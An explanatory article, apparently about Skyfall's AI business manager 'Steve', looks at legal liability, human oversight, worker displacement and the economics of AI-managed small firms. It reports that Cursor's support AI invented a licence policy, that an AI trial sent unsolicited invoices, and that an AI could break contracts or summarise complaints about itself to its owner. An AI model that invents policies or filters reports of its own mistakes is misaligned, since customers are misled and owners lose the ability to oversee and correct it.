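A false statement can be expensive even if nobody sues. In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes software for programmers, told users that their licences worked on only one device. The agent had invented the policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions before the company could correct the mistake (Fortune, 2026). If ten customers left the imaginary company that charges $100 a month, it would lose $1,000 in the first month, more than Air Canada had to pay Moffatt in total.

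### Unlawful marketing and broken contracts

Marketing law also holds the business responsible, not the software. The US CAN-SPAM Act forbids misleading subject lines in commercial email and gives a sender ten business days to honour an opt-out request. Each unlawful email can bring a penalty of more than $50,000. A company can't avoid these duties by hiring someone else to send its messages, so it is unlikely to avoid them by using an AI.

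Canadian law is stricter, which matters to Skyfall because most of its researchers are in Toronto. It generally requires consent before a business sends a commercial message, and allows penalties of up to C$10 million for an organisation. Directors and officers can be personally liable if they authorised a violation or acquiesced in it. An owner who saw complaints about an agent's emails and left the agent running would be in a much worse legal position than one who stopped it at once.

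Intent is harder to prove with unsolicited invoices like those in Bottleneck Labs' September trial. Fraud usually requires that somebody knew a claim was false, and an owner who had never seen the invoices might truthfully deny knowing. American consumer protection law fills part of this gap by letting the Federal Trade Commission act against a deceptive practice without proving intent. The recipients would still have to find out who was behind the invoice.

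The law is clearer on contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. In an invented case, Steve promises 50 customers a price of $100 a month for a year, then raises it to $120 after three months. The company has broken 50 contracts and owes the customers $9,000 (50 × $20 × 9 months), whether the AI forgot the promise or chose to ignore it.

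In law, an agent is usually a person or company that acts on another's behalf, such as an employee who signs a lease for a shop. Calling an AI an "agent" can therefore be misleading, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A company can sometimes escape a deal by showing that an employee plainly had no authority to make it. It is unsettled how far an owner could use that defence for an AI with its own instructions and spending limits.

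A customer who wins a claim may still collect very little. If each of Skyfall's businesses is a separate company, the customer could normally recover only from that company's assets, which may amount to some software and a few thousand dollars. But Skyfall, unusually, built the AI, owns the businesses and runs Steve, so a customer might argue that Skyfall itself was careless. If Skyfall later supplies Steve to other owners, its contracts with them will largely determine who bears a loss.

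### What "in some capacity" leaves open

Kaheer Suleman's remark that people should always remain responsible "in some capacity" is compatible with nearly all of these arrangements. The law already makes the company responsible and requires a Delaware corporation to have at least one human director. But it does not ensure that any human understands a decision before the AI carries it out.

UNLEASH asks "What capacity?" and argues that the answer matters in practice because organisations learn when information about a mistake reaches someone with both the authority and the responsibility to change course. If the machine makes the decisions and a person only bears the consequences, that learning stops.

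Skyfall's November design meets part of this requirement, because the owner controls Steve's goals and permissions and approves some of its actions. But the owner's time is limited. If Steve made 1,000 decisions a week and the owner spent five hours checking them, each would get 18 seconds. The owner therefore has to rely on general rules and check a sample of decisions. The owner also needs a way to hear from customers directly, because otherwise Steve would be summarising complaints about itself.

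Yahnite (2026) writes in *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership* that when a business follows confident but mistaken advice from an AI, employees lose their jobs and customers get poor service. Yahnite, a part-time sales leader for several small and midsize companies, describes a chief executive who came to a meeting with a chatbot's recommendation for ZoomInfo, a service for finding potential customers. Yahnite recommended a competitor, Apollo, as better suited to the company's budget and needs.

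The anecdote is weak evidence against Steve because Steve is supposed to work from the company's own records. Yahnite also sells the kind of advice that an AI manager would replace. But the point about consequences holds, because Steve loses nothing if a business closes, so the incentive to prevent that has to come from the people who own it and set its limits.

The phrase "in some capacity" would mean much more if Skyfall named one person for each business who could stop Steve at any time, would receive complaints directly and would have to explain serious mistakes in public.

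### The people who worked at the acquired businesses

The businesses Skyfall sought in July had at most five contractors or employees. Pasupalak told BetaKit that any workers would receive a "generous departure package" and help finding a new job through Skyfall's network. The promise did not include an offer to stay and work with the AI.

According to Stanciuc, Skyfall had not said by November whether anyone worked at the three businesses it bought. Nobody else lost a job if the previous owners ran them alone, but up to 15 people did if each business had five workers, the top of Skyfall's range. Adding the five planned start-ups at the same size would raise the maximum to 40.

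Those are small numbers, but the promise matters a good deal to the people it covers, because workers at very small companies have little legal protection. US federal law does not require severance pay, and its rule on 60 days' notice of mass layoffs generally applies only to employers with at least 100 workers. Contractors usually have only the rights in their contracts. "Generous" severance could mean two weeks' pay or a year's. Skyfall could publish how many people worked at each business, how many left and how many months' pay they received.

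### Creative work and lost wages

Pasupalak wants to replace this work because he thinks most people would be better off without it. In an X post that Gil quotes, he wrote that Skyfall wants to free humanity from "monotonous boring operational tasks". He expects people to turn to artistic and creative work instead, and compares AI to the printing press, which ended the need for scribes and moved their work elsewhere.

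This argument has some merit. Even the sceptical UNLEASH commentary supports using AI for invoices and scheduling. The argument is strongest for people selling small software companies, since an owner who is tired of answering support emails could receive up to $1 million and be free to do something else.

An employee of the same company has no such sum. Operational work may be dull, but it is the employee's income, and Skyfall's plan replaces that income only for as long as the departure package lasts. The printing press comparison doesn't help much either, because people who lose work in old trades may not be hired in the new ones. Gil calls the founders' vision "downright naive".

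Workers who keep their jobs do not necessarily get to keep the time AI saves them. UNLEASH observes that employees who finish in half the time are often given twice as much work, which gives them a good reason to keep quiet about how they use AI. BetaKit notes that some studies have found AI can intensify work.

BetaKit also cites a Quartz report on an open letter in which over 200 economists and other researchers warned that AI could cause "large-scale job displacement". Three tiny acquisitions can neither confirm nor refute a warning about the whole economy, but the letter is relevant because Skyfall's plan involves such displacement by design. Many companies adopt AI hoping that their existing staff will get more done, whereas Skyfall wants businesses that need almost no staff.

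### What cheap management would mean for buyers of small firms

Rocketable is another buyer with this plan. Its founder wants to run software businesses with teams of AI agents "instead of humans", according to the company's page at Y Combinator. On the page, Rocketable invites offers from owners of products that make between $250,000 and $600,000 a year in profit. The company also says it will probably have to hire a small team to build the platform, so the plan creates a few technical jobs while removing others.

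Small companies are awkward to buy because a manager's salary can consume much of the profit. PYMNTS suggests that private equity firms and other buyers could find these purchases much more attractive if software managed the companies. In an invented example, a buyer pays $960,000 for the company with 200 customers and would have to pay a manager $90,000 a year. An AI that did the job for $30,000 would save the buyer $60,000 a year, adding about 6 percentage points to the annual return on the purchase.

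The saving depends heavily on what the AI costs. Luna cost about $6,500 a month in San Francisco. At that rate, an AI manager would cost $78,000 a year and save this buyer only $12,000. The buyer would also have to pay someone to handle the approvals, tax filings and legal duties that remain with people. The same $78,000 would be 31% of the profit of the smallest business Rocketable wants and 13% of the largest, which may be one reason to look for companies bigger than Skyfall's.

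If AI management became cheap and reliable, buyers might not keep the savings for long. If several buyers used similar systems, they would bid up the price of good small companies until much of the benefit went to the owners who sold. Prices could fall for companies with weaker products, because AI would also make it cheaper to build a competitor. Employees without a share in the business would gain nothing from a higher sale price unless the seller or buyer chose to pay them more when they left.
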